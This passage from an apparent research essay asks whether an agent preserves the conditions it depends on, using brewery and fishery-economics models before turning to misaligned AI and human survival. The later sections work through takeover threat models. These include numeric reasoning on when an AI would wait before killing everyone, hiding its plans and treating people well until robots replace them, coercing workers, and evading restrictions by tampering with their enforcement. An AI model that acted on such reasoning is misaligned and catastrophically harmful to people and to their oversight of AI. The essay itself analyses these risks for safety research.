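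Profit and beer are more like the restaurant than the cake, because there is always another year's profit to make and beer to brew. An agent that pursues an open-ended total also can't be sure what it will need later, so it has some reason to protect things it isn't using now. The preservation argument is therefore considerably stronger for such an agent than in the cake example.

But even the chef protects the restaurant's overall success, not every part of it at every moment. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post points out that restaurants sometimes close for renovation. This may be good for the restaurant, but the chefs can't cook or earn anything while it is closed. Similarly, a brewery might drain its spring for a year to deepen it. The spring would later supply more water, but the village would suffer badly during that year.

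The argument also assumes an agent that plans well, but real agents often lose sight of what a task is for. Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses this with Wentworth in the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes gives the example of someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater they want to look nice in that evening. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. Byrnes thinks people mostly avoid such plans because they keep the evening in mind while they think about the dryer. Wentworth replies that people often do get caught up in a subgoal and forget the goal behind it. Byrnes agrees, but says they later notice the failure and learn from it. Learning from failure works for sweaters because a person can buy another one, but it gives much less protection to a spring that the brewery can ruin only once.

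### Other cooks and enemies

Wentworth and Lorell hope to use this pattern to build safer AI that is corrigible, which roughly means that it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't work against them. They suggest that many goals may require agents to leave the same things alone. If so, an agent that avoided interfering with those things would rarely get in anyone's way, and developers might not need to give it a terminal goal.

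Max Harms, who has tried to define corrigibility formally, objects that the restaurant example makes this look easier than it is. The other chefs already want what the first chef wants, and any two agents who know they share a goal will try to coordinate, so their cooperation doesn't show how the chef would treat people with other goals. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicts that an agent built only to pursue what is useful for most goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He also asks whether it would let anyone else use its resources, since it might learn to guard them against people.

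The authors reply that Harms is thinking about agents, while they are thinking about constraints on goals. Their agent would build batteries and computers only where this didn't interfere with a wide range of other goals, and it would leave them easy for others to use. Harms found this clearer and called the idea neat, but he still doubts that fixed constraints would work. A clever agent can get around loose constraints, and strict ones may stop it from doing anything. An agent with only constraints also can't check a doubtful step against a terminal goal, as an agent with such a goal could, or ask the person it works for, as a corrigible agent could.

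This dispute matters less for the preservation argument than for the larger proposal. A proxy-maximiser has a terminal goal, so it can check whether a step would damage something it needs. Harms also accepts that an agent has reason to keep its subgoals from undermining the goal they serve. His objection does mean that we can't extend the argument from what the agent needs to what people need unless we show that the agent needs those people or that their needs coincide with its own.

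The authors later said that they don't expect hard constraints either. They endorsed a commenter's suggestion that a powerful agent could give every resource an internal price and charge each of its activities for what it uses. The price of an hour of a robot's time, for example, would be what the agent loses by not using that hour elsewhere. The agent would take care of each thing in proportion to what that thing contributes to its goal, and something that contributes nothing would have a price of zero. Another commenter remarked that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

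One commenter argues that the whole approach breaks down in warfare and law enforcement, where other agents are trying to stop you. Bombing a hostile army's factories also destroys everything around them. An opponent who might drain your resources also gives you reason to be less predictable, trust people less, try to win quickly and take more resources from elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of the habits that served the chef well. Another commenter doubts this, because someone fighting an opponent still has reason to avoid plans with many side effects. A third says that AI systems could do much valuable work, such as alignment research, without facing much opposition.

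The objection makes the six premises harder to satisfy but does not refute them. A retreating army that needs food may still burn fields that could have fed it, because it may lose more by feeding the enemy than by going hungry. Similarly, a brewery that shares its spring with a rival might do better to ruin the spring if it can survive on stored water and the rival can't. Stored water is then a substitute for the spring, and the damage to the rival makes it worth using.

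Another objection is that the reasoning fails once an agent can overcome everyone else, because other people's goals no longer constrain it. The objection holds for constraints that depend on other people's power to retaliate. A brewery that fears neither the courts nor the village can ignore both. But power alone doesn't remove a physical need, so even the most powerful brewery needs water until it finds a substitute.

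People are also harder to handle as a background condition than springs and ovens, because an agent can change what they want. Byrnes classes Wentworth and Lorell's proposal as a way of limiting an agent's impact, and objects that it can't distinguish good advice from manipulation. Both change what a person wants, and even plain facts can have a large effect. The same problem arises with a firm that needs customers who want to buy. It could make something they like or make them want what it already sells. Either way it preserves the background condition, since the customers keep buying.

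### How much of a condition the agent keeps

Even if all six premises hold, they don't determine how much of the condition the agent will keep. An example with invented numbers shows how little it might be. The brewery has 100 workers. It assigns x of them to brewing and y to looking after the spring, so x + y = 100, and its output of beer is x^0.9 × y^0.1. If nobody looks after the spring, output is zero, so the brewery can't do without the spring.

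Adding one worker to brewing raises output by a fraction of about 0.9/x, while adding one to the spring raises it by about 0.1/y. If one is larger, the brewery can make more beer by moving a worker to that job. At the best split they are equal, so 0.9/x = 0.1/y and x = 9y. With 100 workers, 90 brew and 10 look after the spring.

The villagers swim and fish in the stream that the spring feeds. Suppose that, taking both the stream and the beer into account, they would like 50 workers to look after the spring.

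| Workers on the spring | Output of beer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 70.8 |
| 10 | 72.2 |
| 20 | 69.6 |
| 50 | 50.0 |

The brewery keeps 10 workers on the spring because raising that to 50 would reduce its beer output by almost a third. The spring is indispensable because the brewery would make no beer with nobody working on it. But how many workers the brewery assigns there depends on how much beer one more would add, and each worker moved there beyond the tenth lowers output. If the exponent on y were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the exponent on x were 0.99, the spring would still be indispensable, but the brewery would keep only one worker on it.

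The brewery also has little reason to move from a nearly optimal split of workers to the best one. Cutting the spring's workers from 10 to 5 would reduce its beer output by only 2 percent, so a small misjudgement could halve the care the spring gets.

In the same example, the owner might overweight the proxy without caring about it exclusively. Let P be the output of beer, and let true utility be T = x^0.5 × y^0.5, which is highest when 50 workers look after the spring. Suppose the owner maximises T × P^w, where a larger w gives the proxy more weight. The best number of workers on the spring is then 100 × (0.5 + 0.1w)/(1 + w). This gives 50 when w is 0, 30 when it is 1 and 14 when it is 9, and it never falls below 10. If beer didn't depend on the spring at all, so that P = x, the number would fall towards zero as w grew. In this example, the brewery's need for the spring limits the harm from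 overvaluation but doesn't prevent it.

Other conditions have a threshold. Suppose the spring stays clean if at least 10 workers look after it and goes foul otherwise, and output is x as long as it stays clean. The brewery will again put exactly 10 workers on the spring. If it grew to 1,000 workers, it would still put only 10 there, whereas the brewery in the first example would put 100. It could then do far more for the stream but would have no reason to.

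Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to keep more than the minimum. Suppose the brewery knows only that the threshold is between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely. With 10 workers on the spring, it has an even chance of 90 units of beer, so it expects 45. With 15 it is certain of 85, so it will keep 15 workers there, although the true threshold is probably lower.

The size of this margin depends on how much the agent still has to lose. Suppose that 10 workers are enough in most years, but each year has a one-in-ten chance of being dry and needing 30. If the brewery has fewer than 30 workers on the spring in a dry year, it loses that year's beer and the spring is gone for good. With only one year left to brew, it expects 0.9 × 90 = 81 units if it keeps 10 workers on the spring and 70 if it keeps 30, so it takes the risk and keeps 10. In any earlier year, taking the risk also gains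 it 11 units on average that year, but reduces the beer it can expect to brew later by a tenth. The risk is therefore worth taking only if it expects to brew less than 110 units later. A brewery that knows when it will close keeps 30 workers on the spring until two years before the end, then cuts the number to 10.

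## When it pays to use up the resource

A brewery that is about to close neglects its spring because it has little beer left to make. An agent with no closing date may do the same if it cares little enough about later years, and then the third premise of the preservation argument fails. Economists have studied this premise for decades, mostly with fish and whales. In the standard model, a single owner controls the whole stock, so nobody else can take the fish it spares. The owner knows how fast the stock grows and wants the highest total profit, with later profits discounted.

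Clark (1973) shows in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that an owner can sometimes make the most profit by harvesting a species to extinction. This can happen if the species breeds slowly, the owner discounts future profits heavily, and even the last animals sell for more than they cost to catch. Clark acknowledges why we might expect the owner to conserve the stock instead: animals get harder to find as they become scarce, and at some point hunting them no longer pays.

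### A fish stock as an investment

Suppose a stock of fish is worth 100 and grows by 5 percent a year. The owner can either catch just the growth and earn 5 a year forever, or sell the whole stock today for 100.

At a discount rate of r, the first year's 5 is worth 5/(1 + r) today, the second year's is worth 5/(1 + r)², and so on. The endless series adds up to 5/r. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that is 167, so the owner keeps the fish. At 8 percent, it is 62.5, so the owner sells them all. The two options are equally good at 5 percent, the rate at which the fish grow.

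An owner can have a discount rate of 8 percent without being impatient. If a bank pays 8 percent, an owner who sells the fish for 100 and deposits the money will receive 8 a year forever instead of 5. In *The economics of species extinction*, Fraser, Roberts and Brock quote the economist Timothy Swanson, who says that a species dies out when people see it as an "inferior asset".

The price of fish can also rise while they stay in the sea. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, derive the general rule from Harold Hotelling's 1931 work on mines. An owner should keep a stock if its growth rate plus the rate at which its price rises exceeds the return on other investments. If the price of fish rises by 3 percent a year, the value of the stock in the example grows by about 8 percent a year, and the owner no longer gains by selling it.

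The percentage growth rate of a real stock varies with its size. Taylor and Weder (2023) explain in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* that economists usually assume a population grows faster in percentage terms when it is smaller, which makes it harder to wipe out. Suppose the sea can hold 100 units of fish, each worth 1 and free to catch, and a stock of S grows by 0.10 × S × (1 − S/100) a year. One more unit left in the sea then adds 0.10 × (1 − S/50) to the yearly growth. The owner should fish the stock down until this added growth equals the discount rate.

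| Discount rate | Stock kept | Sold at once | Yearly catch afterwards | Total value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35 | 65 | 2.3 | 141 |
| 6% | 20 | 80 | 1.6 | 107 |
| 8% | 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 101 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Even the owner with a 3 percent discount rate removes about two thirds of the fish. The owner with an 8 percent rate leaves a tenth of them, but is only about 1 percent better off than if it had taken them all. An owner takes every fish once its discount rate reaches 10 percent, the fastest rate at which these fish can grow.

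### When there are too few left to be worth saving

A low discount rate doesn't always save the stock. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births and the species dies out even if nobody harvests it. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves that if a stock starts close enough to this minimum, the owner does best by harvesting it to extinction at any discount rate above zero. The only other requirement is that harvesting is still profitable when the stock is somewhat below the minimum.

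This is because killing the animals brings in income immediately, while the population takes time to rebuild. Just above the minimum, births barely exceed deaths, so the population hardly grows. The closer the population starts to the minimum, the longer the owner must wait for a worthwhile harvest, and the less that harvest is worth today.

For example, suppose a herd needs at least 100 animals to survive. The number above 100 grows by 5 percent a year until the herd reaches 1,000, after which the owner can take 45 animals a year forever. Each animal taken brings a profit of 1, and the discount rate is 3 percent.

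| Animals now | Years until the herd reaches 1,000 | Value today of rebuilding or keeping it | Value of killing all now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 139 | 24 | 101 |
| 110 | 92 | 98 | 110 |
| 120 | 78 | 150 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The same owner would preserve a herd of 120 and destroy a herd of 110. Cropper concludes that the size of the starting stock can matter more than the discount rate. She also points out that a stock may be near its minimum because hunters once had free access to it. An owner who then takes over may have good reason to destroy what remains.

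Starting size also matters in Cropper's second result, which covers species with no minimum viable population. If the owner's discount rate is higher than the species' maximum growth rate, and there are no fixed costs, the owner does best by driving a small enough stock to extinction. A large stock may still be safe, because each extra animal caught in the same year adds less to the owner's benefit, so the owner can gain by spreading a large harvest over time. Clark's model has no such gain because profit rises in proportion to the catch.

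### Costs that rise as the fish run out

The argument so far has assumed that the last fish costs no more to catch than the first. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, shows how much this assumption matters. He was replying to the economist Vernon Smith, who had argued that driving any species to extinction can be the best plan if it grows slowly enough. Smith assumed that halving both the fish and the fishing crews would halve the catch, so each crew would catch as much as before. A small enough fleet could then make a profit however few fish were left.

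Sinn objects that when there are half as many fish, each crew catches less because it has to search the same amount of water. Suppose a day's fishing costs $100, a fish sells for $10, and a crew catches one fish a day for every 50 in the bay. With 500 fish in the bay, the crew catches ten and breaks even. With fewer fish it loses money, so the owner leaves the last 500 alone at any discount rate. When Sinn makes this one change to Smith's model, extinction is never the best plan.

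He allows two exceptions. Fish that gather in dense shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch even when few remain. And the minimum viable population may be larger than the number at which fishing stops paying. If the fish in the bay need 600 to survive, the owner can profitably fish them below that number, and the stock will die out even though the last 500 aren't worth catching. Sinn wondered whether this second exception would still hold for an owner who plans ahead. Cropper's proof shows that it does for stocks close enough to the minimum, even if the cost of catching the last animals rises without limit.

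Rising costs also give the owner a reason to keep more fish than this bare minimum. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, study an owner whose profit depends on the size of the stock as well as on the catch. A fish left in the sea breeds and also makes other fish cheaper to catch. If it produces 5 percent of its value in new fish and saves another 4 percent in next year's costs, it earns about 9 percent. An owner with a discount rate of 8 percent should therefore leave it there, even though the fish grow by only 5 percent. Olson and Roy prove that conservation can be best even if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate at every stock size, provided the cost saving is large enough.

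In their numerical example, leaving one more unit of fish in the sea never yields a return of more than 37 percent in the next year's stock. If profit depended only on the catch, any discount rate above that would lead to extinction. But at a discount rate of 45 percent, the owner still conserves the stock if it starts above a critical size, and harvests it to extinction if it starts below. At 47 percent, the owner destroys both small and large stocks and conserves only those in between. Large stocks are destroyed because, in this example, having more fish now makes it less valuable to leave fish for next year. An owner with a large stock would leave so few that it is better to take them all at once. At 10 percent, the stock survives from any starting size, and if it is small, the owner stops fishing until it recovers.

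### Good years and bad years

When the brewery didn't know how many workers its spring needed, it kept a few extra to be safe. *On Risk Aversion and the Theory of Optimal Management of Renewable Resources* (Mitra and Roy, 2011) shows that uncertainty about growth can have the opposite effect. In its model, a small stock grows faster than the discount rate even in the worst possible year. The owner would always let a small stock recover if growth weren't random, but with randomness the best plan may let the stock shrink in every bad year, however small it already is, so that it eventually comes arbitrarily close to zero.

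This depends on the owner's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as the owner gets more. In a good year, a saved fish becomes two instead of remaining one, and the whole harvest doubles too. If relative risk aversion is 2, doubling the harvest cuts the value of one more fish to a quarter, so the two fish together are worth half as much as the one fish would be in a poor year. The chance of good years then gives the owner less reason to save. If it is 0.5, doubling the harvest cuts the value of one more fish only to about 0.7 of what it was, so the two fish are worth 1.4 times as much as the one, and the chance of good years gives the owner more reason to save.

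Mitra and Roy prove that the dividing line in their example is 1. The stock can dwindle towards zero under some combinations of growth, discounting and luck above that line, but under none below it. They also give an example of an owner who is very risk-averse when the harvest is small and much less so when it is large. If the best years are good enough, this owner's stock never falls below a certain safe level once it starts above it.

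An agent that adds up its proxy over time would preserve the resource, since it values the thousandth fish as much as the first. An owner who badly needs some harvest every year is at greater risk of using the resource up.

### Did profit doom the blue whale?

Clark applied his reasoning to blue whales, which breed slowly. In *The price of whales*, Cherfas concludes that whalers make more money by killing all the whales they can and investing the proceeds elsewhere. He calls the depletion of the best stocks and the oversized fleets "entirely rational responses" to the pursuit of profit.

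But the blue whale had no sole owner. *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (Clark and Lamberson, 1982) reports that Norwegian whalers introduced seagoing factory ships in the 1926 season, and that the international industry then expanded until it had depleted many valuable stocks. The International Whaling Commission had only limited success in restraining it until 1975. *Über die ökonomische Nutzung der antarktischen Bartenwale* (Wacker, 1987) reports that the commission took over from earlier industry agreements an overall limit of 16,000 "blue whale units", each based on the average oil content of a blue whale. A shared limit gives each fleet a reason to catch whales before the others do. As with Parfit's fishermen, one crew's restraint would have made little difference, so the whales' decline is little evidence for or against the third premise.

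Perrings and Kinzig raise a different objection, that Clark's conclusion assumed the price of whales would not rise enough to make up for their slow breeding. Prices sometimes rose a great deal in the earlier American hunt for other species. McCollough and Check (2010), in *The Baleen Whales' Saving Grace*, report that a pound of whalebone, used in corsets and umbrellas, cost an average of $20.57 in the 1860s and $140.70 at its peak in 1904, both in 2008 dollars. The price rose about 5 percent a year, which an owner could have added to the whales' own growth. But the market collapsed a few years later, when flexible steel replaced whalebone and fashions changed, so an owner who kept waiting would have lost most of the gain. Because nobody owned the whales, the high prices encouraged more hunting.

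The best evidence for Clark's side is *Saving the Whales* (Allen and Keay 2004), which studies a different species, the bowhead whale of the eastern Arctic. Allen and Keay asked whether rules designed only to maximise the profits of the early Dutch whaling industry could have saved the bowhead. Under the assumptions they consider more realistic, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales, so ending the race between whalers would not have been enough to save them. Such rules could have done both under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, but Allen and Keay find those assumptions implausible.

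The blue whale survived, and Clark's conclusion about it was about "economic extinction", when too few animals are left to be worth hunting. Fraser and colleagues report that many researchers doubt that hunting alone will usually wipe out a species, because the last animals cost too much to find. They think extinction is more likely when heavy hunting is combined with another pressure, such as habitat loss.

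### Impatient owners and self-defeating ones

The owner who sells the fish and banks the money at 8 percent is neither impatient nor self-defeating. If the owner's proxy is money, it ends up with more money every year. The bank deposit replaces the fish as the source of that money, so the fourth premise, that the agent has no cheaper substitute, also fails.

An owner whose proxy is the number of fish caught can't do this, because caught fish don't earn interest. If it takes all 100 now because it discounts later catches at 8 percent, it is impatient. An owner who takes 5 a year will have caught just as many after 20 years and will still have the whole stock. But the impatient owner wanted the highest discounted total, and taking all 100 now achieves that. It would defeat its own goal only if it wanted the largest total catch, with every year counted equally.

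A constant discount rate also keeps the owner's plans consistent. Thirty years later it may wish that it had kept some fish, but at no point would it have wanted to leave fish that it had earlier planned to take. An owner that gives extra weight to the present can keep changing its plans. Suppose it counts this year's catch double and discounts later years at 3 percent, and its boat can take at most 20 units a year from the stock of 100, which grows by 5 percent a year. Taking 20 units now is worth 40 to it, while leaving them in the sea forever is worth only 33. So it takes 20 and plans to catch only the growth of the rest from next year on, a plan it values at 173. But it reasons the same way each year, and within six years it has caught everything. By the standard it had at the start, this is worth only 124, compared with 167 for taking just the growth from the beginning, even though the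 owner misjudged nothing about the fish.

Self-defeating decisions can leave an owner in a position where using up the resource is the best choice. In Cropper's herd example, an owner who starts with 1,000 animals and carelessly kills 890 of them loses a good deal of profit, but killing the remaining 110 is then the best plan. The whaling fleets may each have chosen well and still earned less together than they could have under a common owner, which would make their conduct collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense.

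We therefore can't tell from an empty sea which kind of agent emptied it. The same is true when artificial agents overharvest. We need to know how they value later catches and whether anyone else was fishing before we can call their conduct self-defeating.

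## Replacing the condition: people as something AI depends on

People may one day be as dispensable to powerful AI systems as the fish were to the owner who could bank the money. Many writers fear that such a system could be misaligned, pursuing goals other than the ones people wanted it to have, and that it might kill everyone to get more resources for those goals. A natural reply is that the system needs people to keep it running. This reply is the preservation argument with people as the background condition, and whether it holds depends mostly on whether the AI has a substitute for them that takes fewer resources.

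### Why killing everyone might be suicide

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this reply in an essay about Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. People would certainly lose such a conflict, but the AI wouldn't necessarily win it.

AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate, and people make and fit replacements for the parts that break. The graphics processors that do most of the computing for today's AI systems also wear out, after about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, which is spread across the globe and has only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved isn't written down. Engineers learn it from other engineers, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed all these people would therefore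 lose the machines it runs on within a few years.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but thinks it couldn't be sure without trying, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on skills it had never used. Good robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have fully capable hands and still find new manual skills hard to learn. The AI could practise first, but people would probably notice, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than hostile intentions. It could also force or persuade the workers to cooperate until it had learned their skills, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries.

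The reply also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI that cares only about next week loses little if its chips fail in six years. AI Impacts answers that such an AI would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. But an impatient AI that stood to gain something immediately by killing people might still do it, like the impatient owner who took every fish at once.

One commenter complains that AI Impacts never considers these problems from the perspective of an AI that wants to solve them, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. The commenter agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for at least some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long.

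### How many people, and for how long?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, has tried to make that question precise. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Its robots would have to maintain the power plants, mine quartz pure enough for chips, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers and construct buildings to house the chips. AI systems clearly could not do this when she wrote in January 2026, but she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten.

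In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debate when AI will stop depending on people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Lee's median estimate is that this dependence will last another 50 years. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that it ends within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never does.

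Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack intelligence, so better AI could make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, whereas nobody will buy a robot if a motor in its elbow fails after a week. He also expects robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and leave the rest to people. Those people would have to live all over the world, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

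Robot production is growing fast from a low base. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, and Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments have quadrupled this year. But most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Industry executives interviewed for *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the robots struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from programmed routines.

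How soon robots could replace the people AI systems depend on is sensitive to how long each robot lasts. As a rough calculation, suppose factories make 44,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, and that 10 million robots would be enough. If the robots never break down, they will reach that number in the eighth year. If each lasts only a week, there won't be 10 million working at once until the fifteenth year, when the factories would be making more than 700 million a year. All this assumes that the robots can do what people do. If they can't yet, the number of robots able to replace people hasn't started doubling. Cotra and Lee disagree roughly on this point.

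They also disagree about the engineers' know-how. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of that knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning by trial and error to recover the rest.

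If she is right, AI Impacts can't rely on people noticing when an AI practises making chips, because they will be paying it to practise. Worker shortages give them more reason to pay. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) and *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) describe an industry that can't find enough skilled people and is driving up their wages. The shortage is good evidence that AI still depends on human labour, but it also makes a substitute more valuable, just as a brewery has more reason to lay a pipe to the next valley when its own spring becomes expensive to maintain.

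### An agent that can wait

According to The Spectator, even pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would probably need people at first.

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, an essay by someone who worked on Google's data-centre hardware, gives this dependence more weight. It argues that outsiders underestimate how often machines break. People repair and copy themselves and are made of abundant materials, so replacing them might never be worth the trouble. For these reasons, the essay puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 5 percent instead of the 15 percent that a prize competition had suggested.

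The AI researcher Richard Ngo replies that this is a good argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually automating them away. The author accepts that this may happen, but hopes that after a century of gradual change our successors will be part human and part machine, and still recognisably like us. A commenter asks why the AI would replace people with improved people rather than with robots that simply obey it. The need for repairs doesn't favour improved people, since the AI only needs someone or something to do the repairs.

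The author also proposes that a fully automated data centre that keeps running without the global supply chain would be a warning sign. Another commenter points out that an AI could kill everyone before it has such a data centre, as long as it can keep going until it has built one. It could keep spare machines switched off, and the parts that fail first, such as fans and capacitors, are easier to make than silicon chips. Even if each chip lasts only six years, a new stock could last 24 years with a quarter of them running at a time, provided chips wear out only while they are running.

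So the AI needs only enough confidence that it could rebuild in time. Waiting may increase its confidence, but people could use the time to shut it down or build a rival. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of this each year, and killing everyone would remove that risk. The AI is 92 percent sure it could rebuild now and expects to be 97 percent sure next year. If it waits, its chance of survival is 98 percent of 97 percent, or about 95 percent. That is better than 92 percent, so it waits. A second year would raise its confidence only to 98.5 percent, and the risk would reduce its chance of survival to about 96.5 percent. It would have a 97 percent chance if it acted after the first year, so it kills everyone then.

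An AI that had nothing to fear from people could wait much longer. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubts that AI could easily wipe out humanity. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND's report lists four requirements for this, one of which is that the AI can survive and operate without human maintainers. Existential Risk Observatory's response, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that an AI already in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could therefore meet this requirement after taking over, while people were still doing the maintenance.

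Life under such an AI might be very bad, because needing people's labour has often been a reason to coerce them. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved, and worked hard to stop them from leaving. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly as it tells them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

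How easily an AI could coerce its workers depends partly on how many it needs. AI Impacts is right that controlling everyone in the chip supply chain would be hard. But Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far before robots can do everything, since the last tasks that need people are widely scattered.

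### What it costs to leave people alone

An AI that no longer needs human labour may still leave people alive if it gains little by killing them. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them anyway. It can take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the sun. Even if it ignores living things, they will freeze when it encloses the sun to capture its light. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the car was invented. Horses that no longer have an economic use survive because some people like them.

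Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth by killing people, and that keeping the Earth livable while it expands might delay it by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very faint preference for or against their survival will outweigh them.

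A pure proxy-maximiser has no such preference. If it gets nothing from people, it will kill them for a trillionth more of its proxy. But a tiny instrumental benefit could be enough to save them. Another commenter mentions trade, scientific value and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that killing people will eventually lose it a thousandth of its resources. The expected loss is a billionth of its resources, which cancels even the largest gain in Christiano's range. The preservation argument can therefore still have some force when people are no longer necessary, provided they are slightly useful and keeping them takes almost no resources.

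The same commenter thinks that preventing people from building a rival would also take few resources, because several AI police for every person would need little compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching for every attempt. This may well be true, but if both options take very few resources, the difference between them is also tiny, and people could outweigh it by being slightly useful to the AI.

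An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, it loses about 0.8 percent of everything it expects to gain from a month's delay, which is eight million times as much as a billionth. Christiano mentions high discount rates as one reason an AI might kill people. He thinks the most likely reason is war between AI systems, because the system that expands a few days faster may end up with a much larger share. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out wars of this kind because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

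Christiano thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, though he puts the chance closer to 50 percent than to 99. Another commenter first gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 percent. These guesses depend mainly on what the AI wants and whether it has to fight, and hardly at all on how long it needs human labour.

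### Whom the AI would keep

An AI with some reason to keep people might leave them as they are, keep a few under its control, or keep them until it can replace them.

An AI's need for labour is a weak reason for it to leave everyone as they are. If it needed 80 million workers, that would be 1 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the total would be larger. But the need for labour would still give the AI no reason to support anyone who used more than they contributed, just as the brewery kept 10 workers on the spring when the villagers wanted 50. A better reason for hope is that the AI would lose almost nothing by leaving everyone alone, so it would have little to gain by sparing only the useful people.

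Keeping a few people under control would serve many of the AI's purposes just as well. One commenter on the data-centre essay expects it to keep people in a "prison/zoo" without any real power. The essay itself suggests that people would be a useful hedge, because they might survive a disaster that destroyed the machines. But this hedge requires only enough people to restart the machines, and the AI doesn't need to give them any say in how they live.

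Dependence most strongly supports the last possibility, that the AI keeps people until it can replace them. Replacing them might take ten years on Cotra's forecast and fifty on Lee's. The delay would matter a lot to the people alive at the time, and they might use it to discover what the AI was planning and stop it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide its plans and treat people well in the meantime, so people could infer little from good treatment about what it would do later.

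### What people need and what the AI needs

An AI could also kill people without intending to. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are more likely than a structure around the sun to make the Earth uninhabitable. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine a general argument of this kind for the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

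The argument begins with the difficulty of specifying what people value. An AI with a badly specified goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. For example, an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of smiling humans might find that microscopic pictures of them count. The pictures would be harmless in themselves, but the AI might dismantle much of the Earth to make more of them. Enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and surroundings to survive. Restrictions will not hold back a sufficiently powerful AI, which can get around them by using people, copying itself or tampering with whatever enforces them.

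Kovarik and colleagues point out that a model can't test this argument unless the agent can take apart almost anything in it and people can die as a result. The fishery models leave this out, because they include the fish the owner needs but nobody who needs the sea for anything else. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complex to solve, while experiments might require building AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

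The distinction matters because people and AI systems need different things. People need clean air, fresh water, food and a mild climate, while computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. The oxygen that people breathe corrodes computers' metal parts. Both people and AI systems would be harmed if a war destroyed the power grid, so an AI has its own reasons to prevent such a war, but it has no direct use for a harvest.

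As long as the AI needs workers, such as engineers to maintain its chips, it has a reason to protect whatever keeps them alive, including their food and air. But this reason extends only to the people it needs. It could house them in sealed buildings with filtered air and let the air outside become unbreathable. If robots later took over the engineers' work, the AI would no longer need to keep the air inside breathable either.

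## Raising the measure without the thing measured

The preservation argument also fails if the agent can raise its measure without the background condition, as the brewer does by writing a larger number in the ledger. Whether an agent gains anything by doing this depends on what it values.

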